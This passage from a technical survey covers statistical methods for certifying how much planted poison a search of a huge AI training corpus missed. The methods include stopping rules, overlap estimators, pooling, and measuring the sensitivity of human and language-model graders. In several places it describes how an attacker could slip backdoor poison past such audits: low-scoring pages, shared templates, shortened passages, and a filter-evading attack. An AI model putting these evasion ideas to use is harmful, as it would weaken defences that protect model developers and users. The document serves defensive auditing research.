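2. Find K, the smallest number of target items that must have been unread at the pause if recall is still below the required level.
3. Compute the probability that the random draws would include as few target items as they did, or fewer, if K had been there. The hypergeometric distribution gives this probability.
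4. Stop if the probability is below δ. Otherwise, draw more documents.

One of their datasets has 5,999 documents, of which 47 are relevant. When the simulated review had found 45 of them, 5,029 documents were still unread. Recall is below 95% if three or more relevant documents remain, so K is 3. Ruling that out at a δ of 5% requires reading about 3,200 randomly chosen documents, or 63% of the unread ones, without finding a relevant one.

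This is the elusion calculation applied partway through a review. For 240 items found in a billion documents and a required recall of 90%, K is 27, and the test needs the same 105 million labels as before. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen repeat the test as labels arrive and do not formally correct for the repetition. In their simulations of random sampling, though, the rule stopped too early in very close to 5% of trials.

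They also propose a version without random draws, which treats the latest stretch of ranked documents as if it were a random sample. This is cautious if the documents the classifier ranked highest were at least as likely to be target items as the remaining ones. On past reviews, this version fell short of 95% recall in 0.95% of runs and saved 17% of the reading on average. The version with random draws fell short in 3.29% of runs and saved 15%.

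The assumption fails in the example with two clusters, because the pages ranked highest after the gibberish contain fewer target items than the pool does. But at 90% required recall, the test would still need about 160 million more documents without a find before stopping, whereas the knee method needed 40. The review might reach the notes before then. An attacker can make this less likely by writing pages that score low.

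### The quantile rule

Lewis and colleagues avoid any assumption about the ranking by drawing a random sample before the review starts. Separate reviewers label documents from the whole corpus until they have found r target items. The main team reviews the ranked documents without knowing which items these are, and stops when it has found j of them. For a required recall of 80%, the argument for choosing j is as follows:

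1. Imagine that the review continues to the end, and list all the target items in the order in which the team finds them. Recall reaches 80% when the team has found the first 80% of the list.
2. A randomly sampled target item is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so it has an 80% chance of being in that first part.
3. Stopping at the j-th sampled item can be too early only if at least j of the r sampled items are in the first part.
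4. The probability of this is the chance of at least j heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Choose the smallest j for which it is at most δ.

Statisticians call the sorted positions of the sampled items *order statistics* and call the point where recall reaches 80% a *quantile*, which is how the rule got its name.

If the target is 80% recall and the team stops after finding eight of ten sampled items, it has a 68% chance of stopping too early. This is the chance of getting at least eight heads in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Waiting for all ten lowers the chance to 11%. At a δ of 5%, the smallest usable sample is 14 items, and the team must find them all. With 22 sampled items it can leave one unfound, and with 30 it can leave two.

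The team fixes j in advance, so it can check after every batch without raising the chance of error. A poor classifier makes the review longer but does not weaken the guarantee. The rule also makes it unlikely that the review will miss an entire large cluster. If 100 of the 250 target items are programmer's notes, 14 randomly sampled items have a 99.9% chance of including at least one note, and the review can't stop until it has found that note. But if the team has to find all 14 and fails to recognise one, it will read the entire corpus. A larger sample leaves some room for such mistakes.

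### The cost of overshooting

A small sample also tends to make the review run too long. When the team has to find all 14 sampled items, average recall at the stop is 93%, although the requirement is 80%. The last items are usually far apart in the ranking, so the extra 13 percentage points can take more reviewing than the first 80.

| Sampled target items | Items the team must find | Average recall at the stop | Random labels needed in the running example |
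|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 56 million |
| 22 | 21 | 91% | 88 million |
| 30 | 28 | 90% | 120 million |
| 129 | 111 | 85% | 514 million |

Lewis and colleagues measured the total cost of sampling and review for nine categories of Reuters news articles, drawing 100 random samples of each size. In most categories, a larger sample greatly reduced the worst-case cost, meaning the highest cost in any run. For one category of medium prevalence and difficulty, this cost was 14 times as high with 14 sampled items as with 30. In another, where 3% of articles were relevant, it was lowest with 129 sampled items.

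The exception was the category for Algeria, to which only 0.24% of articles belonged. Finding one by random sampling meant labelling about 410 others, while the ranked review found every one within 6,400 documents. Overshooting could never add many documents to the review, so the smallest sample required the least labelling overall. A poisoned corpus would be far more extreme, since random sampling would take about four million documents per find. Overshooting also does less harm to an auditor removing poison, who gains from every extra find, than to a litigant, who may have to give an opponent more documents than the law requires.

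### How the rules did on real reviews

Repke and colleagues compared 15 rules in 223 simulated reviews of 81 datasets. The table shows some of their results for a required recall of 95%.

| Rule | Runs that missed 95% recall | Average recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hypergeometric test | 0% | 100% |
| Quantile rule | 0% | 100% |
| QuantCI | 0% | 100% |
| Fitted exponential curve | 23% | 84% |
| Total scaled up from the first random sample | 51% | 89% |
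| Point process | 60% | 53% |
| Quant | 91% | 24% |

Average recall was 90% for the knee method but only 34% for stopping after a fixed run of irrelevant records. Some of those runs may have occurred in the random sample at the start, before the ranking had any effect.

The hypergeometric test was the only method that never stopped early at every recall target. QuantCI missed 80% recall in 3% of runs, and the quantile rule missed it in 1%, which is within its stated δ. Avoiding early stops required extra reading. After reaching 95% recall, reviewers still read an average of 34% of the remaining records under the hypergeometric test and 52% under the quantile rule, not counting the labels needed to find the sampled items.

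Müller-Hansen co-authored both the hypergeometric test and this comparison. A bigger limitation for audits is that relevant records averaged 5% of each dataset, 200,000 times the prevalence in the running example. The team left out datasets with very low prevalence.

Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, trained a neural network to decide when to stop reviewing. Their method splits the ranking into 100 batches. After each batch, the network receives the share of relevant documents in the batches already read, a classifier's estimates for the rest, and the required recall. In training, its total reward rises until the review reaches the required recall and falls after that.

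On 45 categories of Reuters news with a required recall of 90%, the network stopped after reviewing 1.8% of the documents on average. Average recall was 92%, but recall fell short of 90% in 36% of the categories. When the required recall was 100%, the review found every relevant document in only 36% of the categories. The method requires little review and often stops close to the best point, but it doesn't guarantee the required recall. It also has to learn from completed reviews, and auditors have few completed searches for poisoned documents. With a billion documents, each of the method's 100 batches would contain ten million.

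### Stopping when the decision is settled

Some reviewers don't need high recall because they are reading to make a decision. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) looked at reviews of whether a medical test is accurate enough to use. One of their rules stops the review when the 95% confidence interval for the test's sensitivity lies entirely above or below 75%. Across 135 such questions, the rule led to the same conclusion as the full evidence 92.6% of the time, with an average recall of 41.5%.

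The same researchers put a price on reading in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026). Their basic rule is to read the next document only if

(chance that it contains decisive evidence) × (value of knowing the truth) > (cost of reading it).

The value of knowing the truth is the expected loss from having to decide now, so it is zero once the answer is certain. The stopping rule was tested on 1,000 patent applications, half of which were invalid because an earlier patent already described the invention. One such patent is enough to settle the question. In its most conservative setting, the rule stopped after 3.4 documents per application, found 7.9% of the relevant ones and led to the right decision 89.1% of the time. The quantile rule always led to the right decision but required reading 2,148 documents, which cost more than the better decisions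 were worth at the assumed prices.

In that setting, a find is always correct, and if the rule stops without one, the decision is always to file the application. The wrong decisions, 10.9% of the total, are therefore all invalid applications that were filed, about 22% of the invalid ones.

The patent rule gives further reading no value after the first find. That suits an audit that only has to determine whether a dataset contains any poison, perhaps to decide whether to reject it, since one poisoned page is enough. If the audit has to remove the poison, the first find should make the auditor search harder, because whoever planted one page probably planted more.

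The auditor could instead give each find its own value. At $0.001 per label, with 50 target items among 999 million unread documents, reading a random document is worthwhile if removing one target item is worth more than about $20,000. A company that expects a backdoor to cost it millions should keep reading to the end. So decision theory does not always favour stopping early, but the calculation requires the number of missed items, which the auditor doesn't know.

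Fletcher and Stevenson use ranking scores and labelled examples from earlier searches to estimate the chance of finding a target item. This is risky when someone may have written the target items to score low. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a corpus contains poison, and that any poison has a 99% chance of appearing in the top 10,000 documents. If those documents are clean, the auditor's estimate that the corpus contains poison falls to 1%. But if an attacker has made the poison rank lower, the clean documents are no evidence that the corpus is safe, and the estimate should still be 50%.

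### Random target items are the scarce resource

With 250 target items in a billion documents, the quantile rule and the random version of the hypergeometric test still work, because neither depends on the ranking. For 90% recall at a δ of 5%, the quantile rule needs at least 29 target items in its sample. Finding them takes about 116 million random labels, compared with 105 million for the hypergeometric test in the example above. Yang and colleagues calculate that a conventional recall estimate with a margin of error of five percentage points would need about 385 target items in the sample, but this corpus has only 250.

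When Repke and colleagues tested the quantile rule, they assumed that experts would know some relevant records in advance. Auditors may likewise have some poisoned pages from earlier work, but as with conformal risk control, pages that were easy to find are a poor substitute for a random sample. If an auditor knows 14 poisoned pages and all are gibberish, the auditor will find all 14 within the first 1,000 documents of the review and stop there, with a recall of 60%.

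## Planted items, overlapping searches and the unknown total

Certifying 90% recall in the running example takes more than 100 million random labels. Auditors can judge how much a search missed in three ways that require less labeling. They can test the search on target items they already have, compare the results of several searches, or treat the combined results of many searches as the total. Each method relies on an assumption about the target items that nobody has found, instead of on random labels.

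### Testing a search on known target items

Suppose an auditor hides 59 target items in the corpus and the search finds all of them. As in the test of a cut-off, this supports a recall of at least 95% at a δ of 5%, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. To support 99%, the search would have to find all of 299 hidden items. If the search misses one of the 59, the supported recall drops to about 92%.

This calculation does not depend on the size of the corpus, so 59 items are enough for a billion documents. The auditor also knows the true label of every planted item without asking an oracle.

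The randomness behind δ comes from the choice of the 59 items, which the calculation treats as random draws from all the target items. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove the guarantee for what they call an audit of relevant items, which requires each item to be drawn independently from the whole population of target items. An auditor can meet this condition by labelling a random sample of the corpus and keeping the target items, but collecting 59 would again take about 236 million labels in the running example.

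Items taken from the candidate set do not qualify, because the search has already found them. Even a search with 10% recall would score 59 out of 59 on them. The auditor must also decide which items to keep before seeing which ones the search caught. Dropping a missed item because it seemed unrealistic voids the guarantee.

Items that the auditor writes or copies from earlier incidents are not random draws either. Suppose the auditor plants only gibberish pages, but a share u of the real target items is something else. A perfect score then supports an overall recall of only 95% × (1 − u), and the test does not measure u. If 40% of the target items are programmer's notes, the supported recall is 57%.

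Planted items are better evidence about losses unrelated to content, such as when a program skips damaged files or an index fails to load part of the corpus. If 59 documents planted at random all survive, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the program skipped at most 5% of the corpus, although all the poison could be in any part it skipped.

In *AI Integrity*, a report on defending AI systems against backdoors, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose planting known-malicious samples for a different purpose. Their "canary testing" is meant to detect whether an attacker has replaced a developer's data filter with a worse one or tampered with its development. A legitimate filter should catch the samples, so one that gets through suggests that someone has compromised the filter. If a tampered filter caught only 90% of such samples, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 29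 got through.

Because the canaries are chosen to be samples that the filter should catch, any miss is a clear warning, but they are useless for estimating recall on real poison. The check can also fail to detect a replaced filter, since one that ignores only the attacker's pages would still catch every canary.

Demonstrating high recall also takes many more planted items. Banerjee and Aarne warn that even a filter that catches 99.9% of poison may let through enough to create a backdoor. To show that a filter is this good, it must catch all of 2,995 randomly drawn target items.

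### Crediting each part of a search

With a random sample of target items, an auditor can also measure what each part of a search contributes. Suppose a search combines exact matching, a vector index and a classifier, and keeps whatever any of them finds. Of 100 target items, exact matching finds 80, the index finds 15 of the remaining 20, and the classifier finds four of the last five. Multiplying the three miss rates gives the overall miss rate: 20% × 25% × 20% = 1%.

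Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari put a lower limit on each part's contribution and multiply the resulting miss rates. With δ divided equally among the three parts, the limits are about 70%, 49% and 25%, which together support a recall of at least 88%. Directly counting the overall misses, one in 100, supports at least 95%. They recommend reporting the direct figure and using the breakdown only to see which parts are worth having. Later parts are the hardest to assess because few items reach them. The classifier found four of the five items that reached it, but five items are too few to support a limit above 25%.

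### Stress tests with altered copies

A search might find every target item in its original wording and lose it after a small change. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's stress test measures this:

1. Fix a procedure for making altered copies, such as a paraphrasing model, a set of spelling changes or simulated scanning errors.
2. Draw target items at random and make a set of copies of each.
3. Run the search on the copies and count the items that have at least one copy it excludes.
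4. Pick one copy of each item at random and count how many of these the search excludes.

The first count gives an upper limit on the share of target items with at least one copy the search would miss. The second gives an upper limit on the average share of copies missed. With 300 items, no misses and a δ of 2.5% for each limit, both limits are 1.2%.

The first measure becomes stricter as the number of copies grows. If each of ten copies has an independent 1% chance of escaping, 9.6% of the items have at least one that escapes. For the second measure, picking a single copy of each item uses less data than averaging over all of them, but it makes the count exactly binomial. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for an average, would add 7.8 percentage points to the observed rate.

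The guarantee covers only the declared procedure. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest that the procedure could be adversarial, with one model keeping each paraphrase close to the original while a second measures the effect of the change. This is a harder test, but it still starts from items the auditor already has, and paraphrasing a gibberish page won't produce, for example, a programmer's note about a routine fix.

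### Estimating the total from overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch have marks. The same method, the *Lincoln–Petersen estimate*, works for two searches of a corpus. Suppose the first finds 180 target items and the second finds 150, with 120 in common:

1. The second search found 120 of the first search's 180 items, or two-thirds.
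2. Assume that the second search is equally likely to find an item whether or not the first one did. It then found about two-thirds of all target items.
3. Two-thirds of the total is therefore 150, so the total is 225. In general,

   total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both.

Together the searches found 180 + 150 − 120 = 210 different items. The estimated joint recall is 210 ÷ 225, or 93%, with an estimated 15 items missed. These calculations need labels only from the two candidate sets.

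Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's proof that such labels cannot bound the number of missed items still applies, so the estimate depends entirely on the assumption in step 2. Suppose the corpus holds 250 target items, including 25 notes that neither search can find. The searches find the other 225 independently, so the overlap is the same as before and the estimate is still 225. True joint recall is 84%. With 2,500 such notes instead of 25, recall would be about 8%, but the overlap and the estimate would stay the same.

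The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of roughly 215 to 235, which excludes the true total of 250, and more data would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

Even a partial blind spot can inflate the recall estimate. Suppose each search finds 90% of 150 gibberish pages and 20% of 100 notes, and the two searches are independent for any given document. On average, each search finds 155 items, and about 125 of these are found by both. The estimated total is then about 191 and the estimated joint recall is 96%, but true joint recall is 74%. The overlap is larger than it would be by chance because items that are easy for one search are also easy for the other.

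Searches that complement each other have the opposite effect. If an auditor designs the second search to look where the first is weak, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high. Overestimating is the better mistake in a safety audit, but the auditor usually doesn't know which effect is larger.

### Chao's estimator

With more than two searches, an auditor can count how many of them found each item. Let f₁ be the number of items that exactly one search found, f₂ the number that exactly two found, and f₀ the unknown number that none found. *Chao's estimator* sets

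f₀ = f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂).

If many items turned up only once and few turned up twice, there are probably many more that never turned up. The formula follows from a short argument:

1. Assume that the number of searches that find a given item follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, where λ can differ from item to item.
2. The chances of zero, one and two finds are then e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ) ÷ 2.
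3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the average of λe^(−λ) over all items is at most the average of e^(−λ) times the average of λ²e^(−λ).
4. In expected counts, this means f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂).

The two sides are equal when all items are equally easy to find. Otherwise the formula gives only a lower bound on the number missed. An auditor needs an upper bound, because underestimating the number missed is the dangerous error.

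*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) uses the estimator to decide when to stop a ranked review. Having several human teams search separately would be expensive, so the method uses five programs instead. Four are different kinds of classifier, each with its own training set and ranking, and the fifth picks documents at random. The system chooses one program at a time to select a document. If the reviewer has already labelled that document for another program, the system reuses the label.

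In the worked example, 120 of 2,481 documents are relevant. After about 500 labels, the programs had found 92 of these, including 40 that only one program found and 33 that two found. The estimated number missed is 40² ÷ (2 × 33), or about 24, which gives a total of 116, close to the true 120. The 95% interval for the total runs from 103 to 145.

They then simulated 2,820 reviews of 94 datasets. If the required recall is 95%, one rule stops when the number found reaches 95% of the estimated total. A more cautious rule uses the upper end of the interval instead of the estimate.

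| Rule | Runs that reached 95% recall | Average recall | Documents read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chao's estimate | 10% | 84% | 23% |
| Upper end of Chao's interval | 70% | 96% | 40% |
| Hypergeometric test with random draws | 100% | 100% | 82% |

The cautious rule saves a lot of reading and usually ends close to the required recall, but it falls short in 30% of runs, so it does not guarantee that recall at a δ of 5%.

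Bron and colleagues argue that the independence assumption is reasonable because one classifier's finds do not affect another's. But in the experiments, all four classifiers worked from the same list of at most 3,000 words, so a document whose most informative words were not on the list would be hard for all of them to classify. The software can give each classifier a different representation of the text, which might reduce this risk, but the experiments did not use that option.

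The random program can in principle find anything, and it accounts for about a fifth of the reading. That helps in a collection of a few thousand documents, but in a collection of a billion, 200,000 random picks have a 0.02% chance of including any particular missed item.

If all five programs find all 150 gibberish pages and none of the 100 notes, then f₁ and f₂ are both zero. The version of the formula for that case gives a missed count of zero, so estimated recall is 100% when true recall is 60%.

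### Pooling many systems' results

Researchers who compare search engines also need to know which documents are relevant in collections too large to read. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme of the US standards institute NIST, introduced a method called *pooling*:

1. Many teams run their systems on the same topics and submit ranked lists.
2. For each topic, the organisers take the top documents, down to a fixed depth, from a chosen set of lists.
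3. Assessors label every document in this combined pool.
4. Everything outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

*Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of TREC's work on COVID-19 literature, explains that a random sample small enough to label would usually contain no relevant documents. Pooling relies on good systems ranking relevant documents near the top and on different systems finding different relevant documents.

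Pooling assumes that the searches together missed nothing, which is a stronger assumption than either overlap estimate makes. In the example with 180 and 150 finds, the pooled total is 210. The first search's recall is then 86%, compared with 80% by the Lincoln–Petersen estimate and 72% if the true total is 250. The searches that formed the pool have a joint recall of 100% by definition.

*How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998) found that TREC's comparisons between systems appeared reliable but that recall was overestimated, because the pools had probably missed many relevant documents. Both can be true because an error in the total changes every system's recall by the same proportion, which leaves their order unchanged. An auditor still needs the total, though the order may be enough for a researcher choosing between search engines.

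Even the ranking of systems can change when a new kind of system arrives. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) tested this with six families of search models by removing each family from the pool in turn and treating the documents that only it had found as irrelevant. On four datasets, this reversed the order of 10, 8, 1 and 0 pairs of systems. Labelling the new documents whenever a system joined the pool removed all 19 errors. An auditor can likewise leave out each search in turn and count the target items that only that search found. A large count suggests that a different search would find more.

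The variety of the pool matters as much as its size. In the TREC-8 collection, people searching by hand contributed most of the relevant documents that no other submission found, according to *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022). Leaving out the relevant documents that only one automatic system had found barely changed that system's score, probably because the human searchers had already found so many others.

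Pools can also become too small as collections grow, a problem Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues studied in *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections*. Such pools favour systems that retrieve documents containing the words of the topic's title, as *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) notes. In an audit, the equivalent would be a pool full of pages that use the predicate's words, such as "backdoor" or "pathogen".

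### What the Total Recall track measured

In 2015 and 2016, TREC ran a Total Recall track for methods meant to find nearly all relevant documents with reasonable effort. NIST lists legal discovery, medical reviews and building fully labelled test collections among the intended uses. Each system submitted documents to a simulated human reviewer, and the organisers tracked how many relevant ones it had found as it submitted more. Some tests ran in a closed environment so that the teams never saw the sensitive data. One of the track's collections, which Bin-Hezam and Stevenson also used, has 34 topics and 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida.

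*TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) describes how the organisers measured effectiveness with a probability sample, in which documents had known but unequal chances of selection. Independent assessors labelled the sample. Weighting the labels as in importance sampling gives an estimate of the total that can include documents no system found, as long as they had some chance of selection.

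*Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, by Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, reports that in 2016 a fully automatic baseline reached a recall of 0.71 after submitting as many documents as there were relevant ones. Two human-assisted efforts reached 0.67 and 0.51 at the same point. The paper investigates how much of the difference could be due to chance and other confounding factors, so the result is weak evidence that automatic methods are better. Even the best of the three was still far from complete at that point.

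A probability sample fixes the main weakness of pooling, but finding rare items again takes a lot of effort. A topic with only 29 relevant emails in the Bush collection would have a prevalence of one in 10,000, which is still 400 times that of the running example.

### An adversary who writes something new

Suppose an attacker plants 150 gibberish pages and 100 programmer's notes, and the auditor knows only about the gibberish. One search finds 135 of the gibberish pages and another finds 130, with 117 pages found by both. Neither search finds any of the notes. Together they find 148 of the 250 planted items, a recall of 59%.

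| Method | What the auditor sees | Recall the auditor would report |
|---|---|---:|
| Planted items | Together, the searches find all 59 planted gibberish pages | At least 95% |
| Overlap | 135 × 130 ÷ 117 gives a total of 150 | 99% |
| Pooling | Everything in the pool counts as the total | 100% |

All three figures describe recall on gibberish. They would be the same with no notes in the corpus or with a million.

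Planted items give the auditor the most room to respond, because the auditor can plant a new kind of document without having found a real example. A colleague who has not seen the search could write ten documents that cause harm in some other way. If the search finds none of them, its recall on documents of that kind is at most 26%, with 95% confidence. Even one miss identifies a weakness that the auditor can repair. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which outside security firms try to poison a model, and these would be a good source of such documents. A search that finds everything the firms write has passed a harder test, but those documents are not a random sample of what a real attacker would write.

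Overlap and pooling can reveal the notes only if some search finds a few of them. Suppose a third search, built on a different principle, finds 40 notes and 20 gibberish pages, and the first two searches had already found all 20 of those pages. Comparing the third search with the first two combined gives an estimated total of 148 × 60 ÷ 20 = 444, which is far above the true 250, while the pooled total rises only to 188, which is too low. Even so, finding 40 new items of an unfamiliar kind is good reason to distrust the earlier 99%.

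For some poison, no such third search exists yet. Banerjee and Aarne describe Phantom Transfer, an attack that gets past filters even when the defender knows exactly what it targets, and they know of no technique that detects it. An auditor could plant examples of this poison and see that the filter misses them. Comparing searches would not reveal it, because searches that all miss the poison overlap exactly as they would if it were not in the corpus.

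## Errors by the reviewers and grading models

Certificates for samples, cut-offs and ranked reviews all treat the oracle's labels as the truth. If the oracle rejects a poisoned page, the audit counts that page as harmless. He, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CascadeFilter*, give a formula for how far this weakens a guarantee. Their system certifies how often its answers agree with those of a large model, and

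true accuracy ≥ agreement with the oracle − Δ,

where Δ is the share of all documents that the oracle labels wrongly. This is little help when target items are rare. An oracle that rejects every document is almost always right, so the formula subtracts almost nothing. An auditor therefore needs two separate error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of target items that the oracle recognises, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of other documents that it wrongly flags.

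### A thousand false hits for three true ones

Suppose 250 target items remain in the excluded pool and the auditor labels a random sample of 11.9 million documents. The sample contains about three target items. An oracle with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, which would be excellent for most purposes, also flags about 1,190 harmless documents. If the auditor counts all 1,193 hits as target items, the upper limit on missed items is about 105,000, which is valid but too high to be useful.

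A person can fix this by rereading all the flagged documents and throwing out the false hits, which takes only about 20 hours at one minute per document.

The second reviewer never sees the target items that the first grader missed. If the first grader has a sensitivity of 80%, it passes on an average of 2.4 of the three target items. If the second reviewer recognises 90% of those, the two stages together have a sensitivity of 72%, which is lower than either alone. Auditors have to use this combined figure when working out what they can conclude from a sample with no confirmed hits.

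To raise sensitivity, several graders can read every document, with any document that at least one of them flags sent for rereading. Three graders who each recognise 80% of target items, and whose errors are independent, would flag 99.2% between them, whereas a majority vote would flag only 89.6%. Accepting every flag can triple the false hits to about 3,570, but rereading them would still take only 60 hours. The gain is smaller when graders make the same mistakes, as language models often do.

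### Dividing by the sensitivity

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend their limit on missed items to an oracle that makes mistakes, provided that the auditor knows a floor s below which its sensitivity never falls:

1. Let p be the elusion rate. A document drawn at random from the pool is a target item with probability p, and the oracle recognises it with probability at least s.
2. The oracle therefore gives a random document a positive label with probability at least s × p. False alarms can only raise this probability.
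3. The exact binomial method turns the number of positive labels into an upper limit U on that probability.
4. Since s × p is at most U, the elusion rate is at most U ÷ s.

At 80% sensitivity, the auditor divides the limit by 0.8. The table applies this correction to 11.9 million labels with no hits and a search that found 240 target items, with δ = 5%.

| Sensitivity | Upper limit on missed items | Recall certified | Labels needed to keep the original limit |
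|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 251 | 49% | 11.9 million |
| 80% | 314 | 43% | 14.9 million |
| 50% | 503 | 32% | 23.8 million |
| 20% | 1,258 | 16% | 59.5 million |

Labelling more documents can make up for low sensitivity only until the whole pool has been labelled. If the oracle has 80% sensitivity, even labelling all 999 million documents leaves a 20% chance of overlooking a single missed item, so the auditor can't certify at a δ of 5% that nothing is missing.

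The correction also assumes that the oracle's errors are independent across documents. If an attacker made all 250 pages from one template, an oracle that misreads one of them will probably misread them all. If there is a 20% chance that the oracle misreads every page from the template, a sample of any size has at least a 20% chance of producing no hits.

False alarms in the pool only make the limit more conservative, but in the candidate set they inflate the reported recall. With a million candidates and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the oracle adds about 100 false finds to the 240 real ones. If at most 249 items are missing, the auditor would then report a recall of at least 58% instead of 49%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require either a limit on false alarms or adjudicated labels before anyone converts the missed count into recall. Adjudication here means rereading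 340 documents.

### Measuring the floor

An auditor can measure the oracle's sensitivity by giving it documents already known to be target items. If it recognises 14 out of 14, its sensitivity is at least 80% with 95% confidence. If it recognises 90 out of 100, the lower bound is about 84%. This bound can also be wrong, so it needs its own share of δ. With 2.5% allotted to the bound and 2.5% to the sample, 90 out of 100 gives a lower bound of 82%, and the limit on missed items becomes about 376.

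The test items have to resemble the items the search missed. Suppose an oracle recognises 98% of gibberish pages and 20% of planted programmer's notes. On a corpus with 150 gibberish pages and 100 notes, its average sensitivity is 67%, so the auditor would multiply the limit by 1.5. But if the search has already found all the gibberish, only notes are left in the pool, and the right multiplier is five.

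The audit sample can't supply the test items because it contains only about three target items. To find any that the oracle rejected, someone more accurate than the oracle would have to reread nearly 12 million documents. In practice the auditor has to plant items, which may not resemble real poison.

The oracle should review these items unmarked and mixed in with ordinary documents. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, recommend this kind of blind review for legal searches. They give an independent reviewer a mix of samples from the documents a search kept and those it excluded, without saying which are which.

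A measured recall floor also applies only to the exact procedure tested. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had people and language models screen the same 1,131 titles and abstracts for a review of how people interpret one another's gaze. They later confirmed from the full texts that 316 of the studies qualified. GPT-5.4 kept 82.6% of these when it received the abstracts in files of about 100, but only 66.8% when it received them all at once.

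### How much human reviewers disagree

An auditor needs someone's label to know whether a test item is a target item, and human experts often disagree. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed a law firm's review of 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. Junior lawyers had labelled every document, and a subject-matter expert had independently labelled a random 1,000, accepting 73. The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the junior lawyers accepted.

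Cormack and Grossman also collected figures for overlap, the number of documents both reviewers accept divided by the number at least one accepts. The last column shows what each overlap implies if both reviewers accept the same number of documents.

| Who judged the same documents | Overlap | Share of one reviewer's finds that the other accepts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Different professional reviewers | 0.158–0.350 | 27–52% |
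| One state archivist, at two different times | 0.602–0.806 | 75–89% |

According to Grossman and Cormack's earlier chapter, two competent teams can expect to agree on at most about 70% of relevant documents. The chapter also cites two studies in which human reviewers' measured recall averaged 59.3% and 50.3%.

Many apparent errors by reviewers and grading models are disagreements about what counts as relevant. Whether a page explains how to culture a pathogen, for example, is open to judgement, and any reader may be unable to meet a sensitivity floor of 95% because there is no settled truth to measure against. The auditor can narrow the question or let one named expert decide, in which case the certificate describes that expert's judgement.

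Disagreement between reviewers can also distort a comparison between search tools. The law firm had reported 88% recall for a generative AI tool and 64% for an older machine-learning tool. But it counted the older tool's finds only if the junior lawyers had also accepted them, and those lawyers rejected a third of what the expert wanted. When Cormack and Grossman applied that filter to both tools, the older one had 64% recall and the generative one 59.5%. Without the filter, the older tool had 97.2% and the generative one 88%, although the older tool had selected about three-quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman developed a rival method, but this part of their argument doesn't depend on it.

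### Language models as judges

People are too slow to label millions of documents, so a language model has to do most of the labelling in an audit of this size. There is decent evidence that a model can label as well as ordinary human reviewers. In the study by Figalová and colleagues, a lead reviewer working alone kept 82.9% of the qualifying studies, a team of four trained assistants kept 82.3%, and two runs of GPT-5.4 kept 82.6% and 82.9%. In the opioid case, the generative tool on its stricter setting had an overlap of 0.421 with the expert, compared with 0.322 for the junior lawyers.

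Grading models also do well in research on search engines. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites work in which the models' labels were comparable to those of TREC's assessors and much better than those of crowd workers. When model labels replace human ones, the ranking of search systems changes little. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites values of 0.8 or more for Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, meaning at least 90% of pairs of systems stay in the same order.

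Many wrong labels can leave a ranking unchanged, but an audit may depend on three documents. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked individual labels from four open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, that judged whether passages from two TREC collections were relevant to a question. The models wrongly accepted 19% to 45% of all passages and wrongly rejected 2% to 11%. Wrong rejections matter more to an auditor, and the 2% to 11% range understates how often the models missed relevant passages, because it is a share of all passages and not of the relevant ones.

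These models are far weaker than the best available, and search engines had already picked out the passages as plausible answers, so error rates on random web pages would be different. Two other findings are more worrying for audits:

- The models' average confidence was above 95% whether they were right or wrong. An auditor can't rely on such a model to send its doubtful cases to a human.
- Shortening a passage without changing its meaning tended to lower its relevance label. Attackers could exploit this to get past the oracle as well as the proxy.

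Models are also inconsistent. Figalová and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same files and instructions twice. The totals were almost identical, but the two runs differed on 94 records, including 29 of the qualifying studies.

*Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) describes an ongoing dispute over whether model labels can fully replace human labels as ground truth. For an audit of a billion documents, the better argument is for dividing the work between a model and people. The model can read the sample, which is too large for people to read. People should still write and label the test items used to measure the model's sensitivity, because a second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

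### When the proxy and the oracle miss the same items

In LOTUS and BARGAIN, the proxy is a small language model that answers the same question as the oracle. Hou and colleagues note that such systems usually measure accuracy as agreement with the oracle. If both models come from the same family, they have probably learned from much of the same text and had similar post-training. If the small model mistakes a planted note for a routine software fix, the large model may well make the same mistake.

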